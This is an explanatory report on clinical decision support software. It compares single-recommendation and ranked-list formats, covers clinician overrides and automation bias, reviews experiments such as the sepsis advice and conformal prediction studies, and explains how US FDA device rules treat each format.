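# Clinician override of decision support that gives a single recommendation: when to allow it and how to train for it

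## Tools that give one answer and tools that give a list

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians patient-specific information or advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists alerts, reminders, diagnostic aids, patient summaries and order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for one condition) as examples.

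A single-recommendation tool presents one diagnosis or course of action, while a ranked-list tool presents several options in order of preference or probability. With either tool, the clinician makes the decision and may disagree with the advice. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change what the tool advises.

Some medical machines act on their own, so a clinician has no chance to disagree before they do. Greenes (2014), in *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support*, separates decision support from decision making and gives the implanted pacemaker as the clearest case of decision making, since it reads the heart's rhythm and stimulates the heart without a clinician's input. Some ventilators also adjust their own pressure and flow. These systems raise different problems and are outside the scope of this report.

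### What goes in and what comes out

A tool needs facts about the patient and a procedure for turning them into advice. The facts come largely from the electronic health record and include age, diagnoses, current drugs, blood results, and bacteria that the laboratory grew from earlier samples. The procedure is the decision rule, which people may write or a computer may learn from data.

Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, built a tool that works from written guidelines. *A usability study to improve a clinical decision support system* describes how the software combines the local antibiotic guidelines with the patient's kidney function, the last six months of microbiology results and any shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. A doctor with the guidelines at hand could in principle work through the same steps.

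Nobody could do that with the tool in the INSPIRE trials, four large experiments in American hospitals. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool worked. When a clinician ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic (one that also kills bacteria resistant to the usual drugs), the software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria that the drug targets. It used statistical models that assessed more than 60 variables and were built on data from 927,008 patients. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard-spectrum drug instead. People chose the 10% threshold. Even a decision rule learned from data usually has a part that people wrote, and that part is often the easiest to dispute.

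### A patient with pneumonia

Choosing an antibiotic for pneumonia is a good running example because the decision is common and serious, and rarely has only one defensible answer. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support* (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026) puts UK admissions at over 100,000 a year, with about one patient in ten dying in hospital. The doctor has to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the microbe, and several drugs would normally be suitable.

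In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman comes to a British hospital with a fever and a cough, and a chest X-ray confirms pneumonia. She is not confused, and her breathing rate, blood pressure and blood urea are normal. She scores one out of five on CURB-65, a severity score, because of her age. She lives alone, so the doctor admits her. Her record lists simvastatin for cholesterol and no known allergies.

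A single-recommendation tool displays:

> Start amoxicillin.

A ranked-list tool displays:

> 1. Amoxicillin
> 2. Doxycycline
> 3. Clarithromycin (stop simvastatin during treatment)

The FDA's examples include both kinds of software. One product recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and another lists order options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia.

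Resistance is one reason to put amoxicillin first among the three drugs. *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the most frequent cause of pneumonia, and Hatton and colleagues report that in the UK about 2% of bloodstream samples of it resist amoxicillin, while 5% resist macrolides, the family that includes clarithromycin. But amoxicillin does nothing against atypical organisms, such as *Mycoplasma*. British guidance covers those only in moderate and severe pneumonia, although the same review notes that patients with mild pneumonia are the most likely to have one. Putting amoxicillin first therefore rests on a judgement about which risk matters more, and the list at least shows that there were other candidates.

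Now the doctor asks about past illnesses, and the patient's daughter remembers that a doctor gave her mother penicillin on a holiday abroad. Her mother's throat swelled, and she spent the night in intensive care. Nobody entered this in her British record. Amoxicillin is a penicillin and could kill her, so the doctor prescribes doxycycline.

Gaps like this are common, and Greenes gives two causes. Many facts about a patient never reach the computer or reach it in a form it cannot interpret, and the model leaves out some of what an experienced physician routinely considers. Greenes therefore wants the physician to check whether a recommendation is reasonable before acting on it.

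A doctor who chooses doxycycline with the single-recommendation tool is plainly overriding it, and has to recall the drug or find it in the guideline. A doctor with the ranked-list tool sees doxycycline listed second. Whether choosing the second item counts as an override is a matter of convention. It seems more natural to reserve the word for choices from outside the list. A hospital that compares override counts between the two formats has to settle this first, or it will find a difference caused by how it counts overrides.

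### Good overrides, bad overrides and no override at all

Suppose that the woman had no allergy, and that the doctor chose an extended-spectrum drug over amoxicillin because she "looked ill". That is also an override, and it may look identical to the first in the hospital's software log. An override is appropriate if reviewers who know the case judge that it was right for the patient. Avoiding penicillin after a near-fatal reaction would pass any such review. The extended-spectrum drug might pass if the notes showed a reason to suspect resistant bacteria, but probably would not otherwise.

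The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, by following it when it is wrong or by failing to act when the machine gives none. The FDA calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission, and adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, where the user has too little time to consider other information. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who sees "none known" and "Start amoxicillin" makes an error of commission by following the recommendation without asking the family. An error of omission might come on the second night, if the patient grows confused and a nurse takes the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing has changed.

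How easily a clinician can depart from the advice depends partly on the tool's design. A soft stop interrupts the clinician but lets them continue, sometimes after they give a reason such as "penicillin allergy". A hard stop is a block that the clinician cannot pass alone, so the order waits until someone such as a pharmacist or senior colleague releases it. The INSPIRE prompt was a lenient soft stop because clinicians could override it for any reason. A drug dose outside safe limits is a typical candidate for a hard stop. Greenes notes that an ordering system can refuse to process such a dose or provide no way to enter it.

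### Four responses to advice

It is tempting to sort clinicians' responses into yes and no. Four categories fit practice better:

- **Accept.** The doctor prescribes amoxicillin as advised.
- **Change.** The doctor prescribes amoxicillin but adds clarithromycin, suspecting an atypical organism, or keeps the drug and alters the dose.
- **Reject.** The doctor prescribes doxycycline.
- **Never read.** The doctor closes the window unread, or has decided before it opens.

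Changing and rejecting are overrides. Accepting is not, and a clinician who never read the advice has not decided anything about it.

The case for treating "change" as a separate response comes from an intensive care study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). In it, 24 clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat real patient cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, a tool recommended how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its model chose among 25 combinations, with five levels of each treatment. Some participants ignored the tool throughout. Others relied on at least part of the advice in every decision, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. But many followed one element of a recommendation, adjusted another and put off a third,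 which the paper calls negotiation.

Their patterns describe a person's behavior over a whole session, while the four categories above describe a single decision, so the two schemes do not match one to one. The finding still matters for counting overrides, because a study that records only agreement and disagreement has to count a half-followed recommendation as one or the other. The researchers also warn that partial reliance could change how well the treatment works in ways nobody has determined. A model that has learned which combinations of fluid and vasopressor were associated with survival offers no assurance about half of one combination joined to half of another.

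Cases where the clinician never read the recommendation are harder to study, because participants in a laboratory know they are there to look at the tool, while clinicians on a ward have other things to do. Hatton and colleagues cite a report that up to 95% of decision support alerts are inconsequential, and clinicians who see enough of those become less likely to use the important ones. A log of mouse clicks shows that somebody closed a window, but not whether they had read it. Similarly, if the tool recommends amoxicillin, a doctor who prescribes it out of habit without looking at the screen will appear in the data as having accepted the advice. A raw override rate therefore mixes disagreement with inattention, and by itself is poor evidence of either.

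### The "Greek Oracle" and what came after

Clinicians had little influence over how the early diagnostic programs reached a diagnosis. INTERNIST-1, which a team at the University of Pittsburgh began in 1971, aimed to diagnose across the whole of internal medicine. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) recalls that the clinician translated the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed the findings in, and watched the program slowly work towards its conclusion. A case typically took 60 to 90 minutes.

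Two members of the project, Miller and Masarie, turned against this way of working. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that early developers had built an over-ambitious model of support into their programs, and that this had helped to keep diagnostic systems out of wide use. The label fits because the clinician brings the facts, waits, and receives the answer, like a supplicant at an oracle. Their objection was partly practical. As Miller puts it in the later history, few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities when faced with a difficult case, so a program that took over the whole problem did more than anyone needed.

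The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), worked in seconds or minutes and let the clinician control the questions. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood, it returned a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, starting with an infection of the heart's lining. A doctor who already had a diagnosis in mind could enter it and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were missing and what to check next.

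In their "Greek Oracle" criticism, Miller and Masarie objected to the passive role that INTERNIST-1 gave the doctor, and were not arguing for lists over single answers. The program could itself end with several diagnoses, and a list of 135 diseases delivered after an hour's wait would have left the doctor just as passive.

MYCIN, an antibiotic adviser from Stanford in the 1970s, shows how a tool can give a single recommendation and still leave the doctor an active part. It sorted the candidate drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices, but its designers chose to present one first-choice treatment. According to Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, the doctor could ask why the program had chosen or left out a drug, rule out a drug and see the next best treatment, or enter a preferred prescription and have the program compare it with its own.

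Many newer tools also score several options. The decision rule in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* uses models trained on data from 93,906 patients to predict the outcome of treatment with each of 13 antibiotics. It then weights the predictions by the preferences that 49 clinicians showed in a ranking exercise. A developer with 13 scores can display the best one, the best three or all of them.

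Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write it, have made the choice of format easier still, because one sentence of instruction determines whether the tool names one antibiotic or ranks three. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes them summarising patients' records and proposing possible diagnoses from clinical notes that older rule-based systems could not process. A model that reads free text might have caught the penicillin reaction if an old letter had mentioned it, but only the daughter remembered it.

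A hospital or developer must decide which format to use, how freely clinicians may override the advice, and what training they need to use that freedom well. The law bears on the choice of format, since US device rules treat a single recommendation and a list differently. Some of the evidence comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians make decisions about written cases. Neugebauer, Ebert and Vogelmann (2020), in *A clinical decision support system improves antibiotic therapy*, gave 77 doctors and 89 medical students one invented case of a urinary infection that had reached the upper urinary tract. They randomly assigned each participant to the open internet, one of two pocket guides, a decision support tool or no aid, and checked the prescriptions against the German guideline. This design allows a clean comparison and puts no patients at risk. It is less suited to studying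 overrides, because participants can discover a reason to override the advice, such as an unrecorded allergy, only if the researchers included it in the case.

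## Choosing between one recommendation and a ranked list

A large experiment with intensive care specialists, on cases where the tool was usually wrong, did not support the argument that hospitals should prefer ranked lists wherever a tool often makes mistakes. The argument is that if the tool's first choice is wrong, the right treatment may be second or third on the list, and the doctor has to think in order to choose. A single recommendation is quicker to read, but a doctor who rejects it gets no further help.

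### Three kinds of advice on sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat written cases of sepsis. For each patient, the physicians chose a plan for fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours.

For each patient, a model finds the 100 most similar cases in a database of intensive care records and groups them by which of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor decisions was used. It then calculates the in-hospital death rate for each group and recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

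The researchers first checked this rule against the records of 6,928 patients whom the model had not seen. Overall, the recommendations scored better than the treatments the original clinicians had chosen. This advantage disappeared in complex cases where the plausible treatments differed widely or the patient had abnormal results in many organ systems. Severe illness alone did not cause the same drop. Clinicians had said they most wanted help with complex cases, so the researchers built the experiment from six complex cases. One was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia who was on a ventilator and whose blood pressure had fallen to 80/45 even though she was already receiving a vasopressor.

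Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, chosen at random. One group saw a single recommended treatment, worded as a plan "you may want to consider". Another saw two or three options to consider, always including that treatment. The third saw one to three options to avoid, the ones with the highest death rates. Physicians worked through four to six cases, one of which, also chosen at random, came without advice.

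Without seeing the tool's output, five sepsis experts had already scored all 14 to 16 possible plans for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient scored higher.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
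| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

The only statistically significant difference between the observed rates was that physicians with a single recommendation did better than those with options to avoid (p = 0.002; chance alone would produce so large a gap about twice in a thousand experiments). The single recommendation's lead over options to consider was not significant (p = 0.14). No format differed significantly from having no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). These p-values account for the number of comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach.

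So the experiment does not show that any of the advice helped. A nine-point lead over unaided physicians may well be real, and a larger study could confirm it. The significant result also calls for some caution. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point scores, but later made the share of optimal decisions their main measure because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave the same ranking of formats, but the difference between the single recommendation and options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

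### How physicians improved on poor advice

The table shows that physicians who saw a single recommendation made an optimal decision 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. Even if they accepted every correct recommendation, they must have found an optimal plan in at least 36% of the decisions where the recommendation was wrong.

They managed this while still using the tool's advice. Their decisions matched the tool's plan 8.0% of the time without the advice and 26.8% of the time with it on screen. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so some physicians evidently followed bad advice that they would not have come up with on their own.

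A shift towards plans close to the recommended one protected the group's results. The researchers placed treatment plans on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one treatment and differed by one step on the other. The share of adjacent plans fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was (p < 0.001). With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

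Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation." In one example, the patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose a conditional plan, in which the vasopressor depended on her response to fluid, 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. The tool could not have proposed that plan because none of its twelve combinations was conditional.

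The 2023 think-aloud study showed clinicians accepting one part of a recommendation and changing another, but it left open whether this helped patients. In these six cases, five specialists usually scored changing poor advice higher than rejecting it outright. This answers the question only in part, because the scores are opinions and no patient received any of the treatments.

Among physicians who saw a list of options to consider, by contrast, the share of decisions matching a listed plan rose from 15.6% to 38.5%, while adjacent plans became no more common, even when the advice was poor. When the listed options were poor, 17.8% of decisions made with the list matched one of them, compared with fewer than 2% of unaided decisions. When the tool warned against a good plan, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

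The physicians' comments suggest why. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians with options to consider complained more about contradictions: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." In the options-to-avoid group, 23 said they would rather know what to do. A physician can easily compare one proposal with the plan they already have in mind, and a mismatch makes them think about the patient again. With three conflicting proposals, they first have to compare the proposals with one another.

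This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few comments and an analysis that the researchers added after collecting the data. The participants' experience also matters. About 78% rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis, and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Clinicians with that experience can improve a bad plan, whereas a junior doctor alone at night might simply carry it out.

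### When doctors see more alternatives

Hospitals often install decision support to change a habit, such as prescribing opioids for back pain. For that purpose, they first need to know whether a ranked list is more likely than a single recommendation to make doctors change their current plan.

For a long time, the standard view was that offering clinicians more options makes them less likely to act on any of them. In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) posted a written case to family doctors in Ontario, 287 of whom replied. The doctors had to decide whether to start a new medicine for a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip. When one medicine was available, 72% prescribed it. When there were two similar medicines, only 53% prescribed either. Apparently some doctors found it so hard to choose between the two that they started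 neither. Redelmeier and Shafir saw similar patterns among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons ranking patients for surgery, and among 41 provincial legislators deciding whether to close a hospital.

The original paper has been cited 622 times, according to *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025), and designers could reasonably conclude from its result that they should keep alternatives to a minimum. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, however, the paper called the psychological effects "often mild" and noted that colleagues, patients and the medical literature often guide doctors before they choose.

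The earlier finding that physicians put off a decision more often when offered two medicines instead of one did not replicate well. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, mailed an osteoarthritis case to physicians in Indiana and received 192 replies. The share who prescribed was 54.5% with one medicine and 56.0% with two. The effect did appear among physicians who did not supervise medical students, of whom 33.3% put off the decision with one medicine and 63% with two. Supervisors put it off slightly less often with two medicines than with one. These subgroups were small, so the differences may be little more than noise.

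A larger trial later found the opposite of the 1995 result. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) recruited 402 American primary care physicians online and gave each two cases. One updated the old hip case. The current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to add an anti-inflammatory drug to the referral. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half the physicians saw one alternative in each case. The others saw two in the hip case and two, three or four in the back pain case.

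Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw two or more. The effect was larger in the back pain case (30.5% against 56.4%) than in the hip case (57.5% against 67.8%). Offering more than two alternatives made no difference. The share of physicians who chose an anti-inflammatory drug was 55.2% when they were offered two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four.

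That flat line helps to rule out random choice, which would have raised the share of physicians leaving the current plan from 50% with one alternative to 67%, 75% and 80% with two, three and four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians sorted the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and that seeing several options of one kind made that kind look like the recommended choice.

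In the trial, women made up 58% of the group that saw one alternative and 41% of the group that saw more. This gap is larger than random assignment usually leaves, and the main analysis did not adjust for it. The researchers also excluded 49 participants after assignment for rushing or failing attention checks. Neither the imbalance nor the exclusions obviously explain an 18-point difference, but a second trial would be welcome.

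More importantly, the trial measured only how often physicians left the current plan. It could not show whether they made better decisions, because the researchers deliberately made the alternatives equivalent. All were anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks, benefits and dosing, and the software drew them at random from a longer list for each physician. Participants were to assume that costs were equal and that there was no single right answer. Staying with the current plan was also meant to be reasonable.

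This removes most of the apparent conflict with the sepsis experiment. In both studies, a list pulled doctors away from what they would otherwise have done. It pulled them towards drugs that most guidelines prefer to opioids in the back pain case, and towards treatments that hardly any unaided physician would have chosen in the sepsis cases with poor advice.

### Lists that change length

The lists discussed so far had a length that was fixed, or nearly fixed, in advance. But three options are too many when the tool's confidence in one answer is very high, and may be too few when its confidence is low. A prediction set is a list that the software sizes to contain the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90%.

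Conformal prediction, the usual method for building such a list, works with any model that gives each option a probability. The developer takes a batch of past cases with known answers, notes the probability the model gave to the right answer in each, and finds a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities exceed. If the cutoff is 0.20, the tool lists every option with a probability above 0.20 for each new patient. A breathless patient with probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.22 for heart failure and 0.05 for a blood clot in the lung gets a list of the first two. A patient with 0.93 for pneumonia gets a single answer.

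In symbols, if C(x) is the list for patient x and y is the right answer, the method guarantees that P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where α is the error rate that the developer accepts (here 0.10). The guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the batch. It may not hold for a subgroup, such as patients who get long lists, and it can fail when a hospital starts to see different patients.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. The set lists the answers that remain plausible but gives no guidance on choosing among them.

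Experiments with the public give some idea of what people do in practice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) paid 450 people to do one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Participants had no help, a fixed list of three answers, or a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

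Prediction sets, which vary in length, beat the fixed lists on all three tasks. They were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained only one. Much of their advantage therefore came from cases where they gave a single recommendation. The experiment had no group that always saw one answer, so it did not test whether prediction sets are better than always giving a single recommendation.

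It does show that people can choose wrongly even when the right answer is on the list. In the emotion task, the fixed list contained the right answer 94% of the time, but participants who saw it were right only 55% of the time, compared with 67% for the model's first choice. On two of the three tasks, people with either kind of list were less accurate than the model's first choice.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people one answer with showing them several. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw no prediction, one answer, ten answers or a prediction set. Overall accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a prediction set. The differences among the last three give little reason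 to prefer one of them.

The averages don't show that the best format depended on how hard the photograph was. On the easy photographs among those the researchers had degraded with blur, frost or snow, people given one answer were right about 90% of the time, compared with 86% for ten answers and 80% for prediction sets. On one group of hard photographs the order reversed, and people were right 17% of the time with one answer, 36% with ten and 45% with a prediction set. The model's first answer was wrong for every photograph in that hard group, and people who saw only that answer did worse than people with no help, who were right 24% of the time.

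Two details from this experiment fit the sepsis results. When participants shown ten answers mislabelled an unspoiled photograph, they had overlooked the right label on their screen in 80% of cases, compared with 60% for participants shown prediction sets. About 60% of participants shown one answer reported using the search tool to look for a better one, compared with 23% and 28% in the two groups with longer displays. A list seems to determine where people look, which can help or hurt.

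Labelling photographs is very different from medicine, and there is less clinical evidence on prediction sets. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested them with cardiologists reading ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The sets improved diagnostic accuracy, particularly in complex cases and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. The gains in those two categories were moderate, at about half and two-thirds of the typical spread in scores. Short explanations of the case raised accuracy further.

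*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with the labels several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but often included classes the experts thought unlikely. A clinician has to spend time ruling out each of these extra classes, and may fail to rule them out.

### A calculation

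A hospital can put these findings together in a short calculation. For a single-recommendation tool, the share of right decisions is

a·r + (1 − a)·c

where a is how often the tool is right, r is how often clinicians follow right advice, and c is how often they recover from wrong advice by finding the right option themselves. For a ranked-list tool, it is

k·s + (1 − k)·d

where k is how often the list contains the right option, s is how often clinicians then pick it, and d is how often they find the right option when the list lacks it.

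In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a tool's single recommendation is right for 70. Clinicians follow it for 90% of those patients, which gives 63 right decisions. They also make the right decision for 30% of the 30 patients for whom the recommendation is wrong, which adds nine, for a total of 72. A ranked list from the same tool contains the right option for 90 patients. Clinicians pick that option for 75% of them, which gives 67.5 right decisions, and find the right option for two of the other ten, for a total of 69.5. The list therefore leads to fewer right decisions, even though it contains the right option for 20 more patients than the single recommendation does.

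The result depends heavily on s. If clinicians pick correctly from the list 85% of the time, the list's total rises to 78.5. The formats tie when s is about 78%. Other changes can also reverse the order:

| Assumptions | One recommendation | List |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 72.0% | 69.5% |
| Clinicians pick correctly from the list 85% of the time | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Clinicians recover from wrong single advice only 10% of the time | 66.0% | 69.5% |
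| The first answer is right 85% of the time, and the list contains the right one 95% of the time | 81.0% | 72.3% |

A developer can use past cases, without involving clinicians, to estimate a, how often the tool's top answer is right, and k, how often its list contains the right answer. The gap between them can be wide. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models that classify cancers, the prediction set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. If a tool's top answer were right 70% of the time and its list contained the right answer in 79.7% of the remaining cases, k would be 0.94. But a long list can still omit the right answer. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial with 22 physicians in which lists of ten diagnoses contained the right one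 in only eight of 16 cases.

The other four rates depend on people, so the hospital has to measure them with its own clinicians looking at the actual display. Published values of c vary a lot, with at least 36% for the sepsis specialists and 17% for the people labelling hard, spoiled photographs. Routine records are a poor substitute for an experiment. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the tool's list 84.2% of the time and its top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. These figures measure agreement with a list the clinicians had access to when they chose, so they should not be read as k and a.

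The formulas also weight every mistake equally. For the woman with the unrecorded penicillin allergy, amoxicillin could have been fatal, while clarithromycin instead of doxycycline would probably have made little difference. A hospital that cares most about rare disasters should count them separately, since the format with the better average may not lead to fewer of them.

### Conditions that favour each format

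A single recommendation is the better choice when the tool's first answer is usually right and a longer list would add little, as with treatments that follow directly from a guideline. It also suits experienced clinicians who form their own plan before reading the advice, because a disagreement can prompt them to look again. A single recommendation also works better when the lower-ranked options contradict the first. For example, an intensive care physician gains little from reading that both giving more fluid and giving a drug to remove fluid have low death rates.

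A list is better when the first answer is often wrong but the right one is reliably near the top, and the clinician can tell the options apart. The pneumonia case meets the second condition because, once the daughter has mentioned the allergy, the doctor can rule out amoxicillin and choose doxycycline, the next option. Sometimes the missing fact is a test result. One breast cancer example in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* has a prediction set of three labels that disagree about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. A doctor who sees all three knows to order another test before treating.

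Lists also make sense when several options are equally good and the aim is to move doctors away from a habit. Altinger and colleagues' result supports showing two options in that situation but does not support showing four. The ECG experiment suggests that less experienced clinicians may also benefit more from a list, although it did not involve treatment decisions.

When the tool has no good answer, both a single recommendation and a ranked list may be unsuitable. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) found that hiding some of a tool's predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate advice did to clinicians' diagnoses and treatment decisions. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view about the hardest photographs, on which people given a prediction set did no better than people given no help.

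### One answer first, the rest on request

A hospital can combine the two formats. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the physician open further options, a design known as progressive disclosure. MYCIN had a similar feature in the 1970s, which let a doctor rule out its first-choice drug and see the next best treatment. In the pneumonia case, the screen would read "Start amoxicillin", with the other options hidden unless the doctor presses a button. A doctor who has just heard about the allergy could press it and find doxycycline.

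In the invented example, the first answer is wrong for 30 patients, and the list contains the right option for 20 of them. If clinicians open the list for half of those 20 and pick correctly 75% of the time, they make 7.5 right decisions. If they recover without the list for 30% of the remaining 20 of the 30, that adds six. With the 63 patients for whom they followed right advice, the total is 76.5, compared with 72 for the single recommendation alone. This optimistically assumes that nobody who opens the list abandons a correct first answer.

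None of the experiments described above tested this design. Its weakness is that the doctor who most needs the other options may have no doubts about the first, and so no reason to press the button. In the sepsis experiment, physicians moved towards the recommended plan about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. A developer could partly fix this problem by having the software open the list automatically whenever the prediction set contains more than one option. The developer would then need to choose the cutoff carefully, because if the list opens for nearly every patient, the design differs little from a ranked list.

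## How US device law treats one recommendation and a list

In the United States, showing one recommendation instead of a list can make software a medical device, even if the decision rule and patient data are the same. A device maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling its product, while software outside the legal definition of a device can be sold without either. The distinction has mattered less since January 2026, when the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules for some single-recommendation tools, though those tools are still legally devices.

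### The four criteria

US law defines a medical device broadly enough to cover software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Software companies feared that the FDA would start regulating stand-alone medical software on a large scale, and according to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), they pressed Congress to clarify the law. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which took five categories of software out of the definition. One of them is decision support for health professionals, as long as its intended purpose meets four criteria:

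1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
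4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the tool's inputs. The FDA counts a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A pneumonia tool that uses the radiologist's written report of a chest X-ray can fall outside the definition of a device, but one that analyses the X-ray itself is a device whatever it displays.

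Criterion 4 has its own list of what clinicians must learn about the tool. It also excludes tools for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the FDA considers clinicians making such decisions unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The argument over format is about Criterion 3, where Congress wrote "recommendations" in the plural but did not say how many a tool must give.

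### From the 2022 rule to the 2026 policy

The FDA read Criterion 3 narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the key passage, under which software was a device if it gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" without several options or the full facts to weigh up. The FDA also counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so software that calculated one failed Criterion 3. Automation bias was part of the FDA's reasoning, and the law firm DLA Piper notes in *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) that the FDA discussed this bias in the 2022 guidance mainly in connection with single outputs.

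On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance without asking for public comment. It dropped the passage on single outputs. The FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. The agency kept this policy in another version issued on January 29. The revision history in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, describes that version as a minor correction to remove references to time-critical decisions.

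The FDA's 2026 guidance keeps the agency's earlier reading of the statute, under which software that provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output fails Criterion 3. A single-recommendation tool that benefits from the new policy is therefore still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements for it.

| Tool | Legal status | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, all four criteria met | Not a device | Device rules do not apply |
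| One recommendation, no other option clinically appropriate, other criteria met | Device | Does not intend to enforce the rules |
| One recommendation, other options also appropriate | Device | May enforce the rules |
| Either format, if the tool analyses images or guides urgent decisions | Device | May enforce the rules |

For a developer, the first two rows have the same practical result while the policy lasts. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not widen its reading of Criterion 3 instead, but point out that enforcement discretion leaves the agency free to change its position. According to DLA Piper, the FDA can withdraw its discretion for one product or a whole category if it later decides that device controls are necessary for safety and effectiveness.

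Exempt software that gives a list is harder to bring under regulation than software that gives a single recommendation. The health secretary would have to issue a final order, after notice and a comment period, finding that the software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA adopted its policy on single recommendations without a comment period and could presumably end it the same way. A developer would have little ground to object, because the guidance does not bind the agency or give anyone rights.

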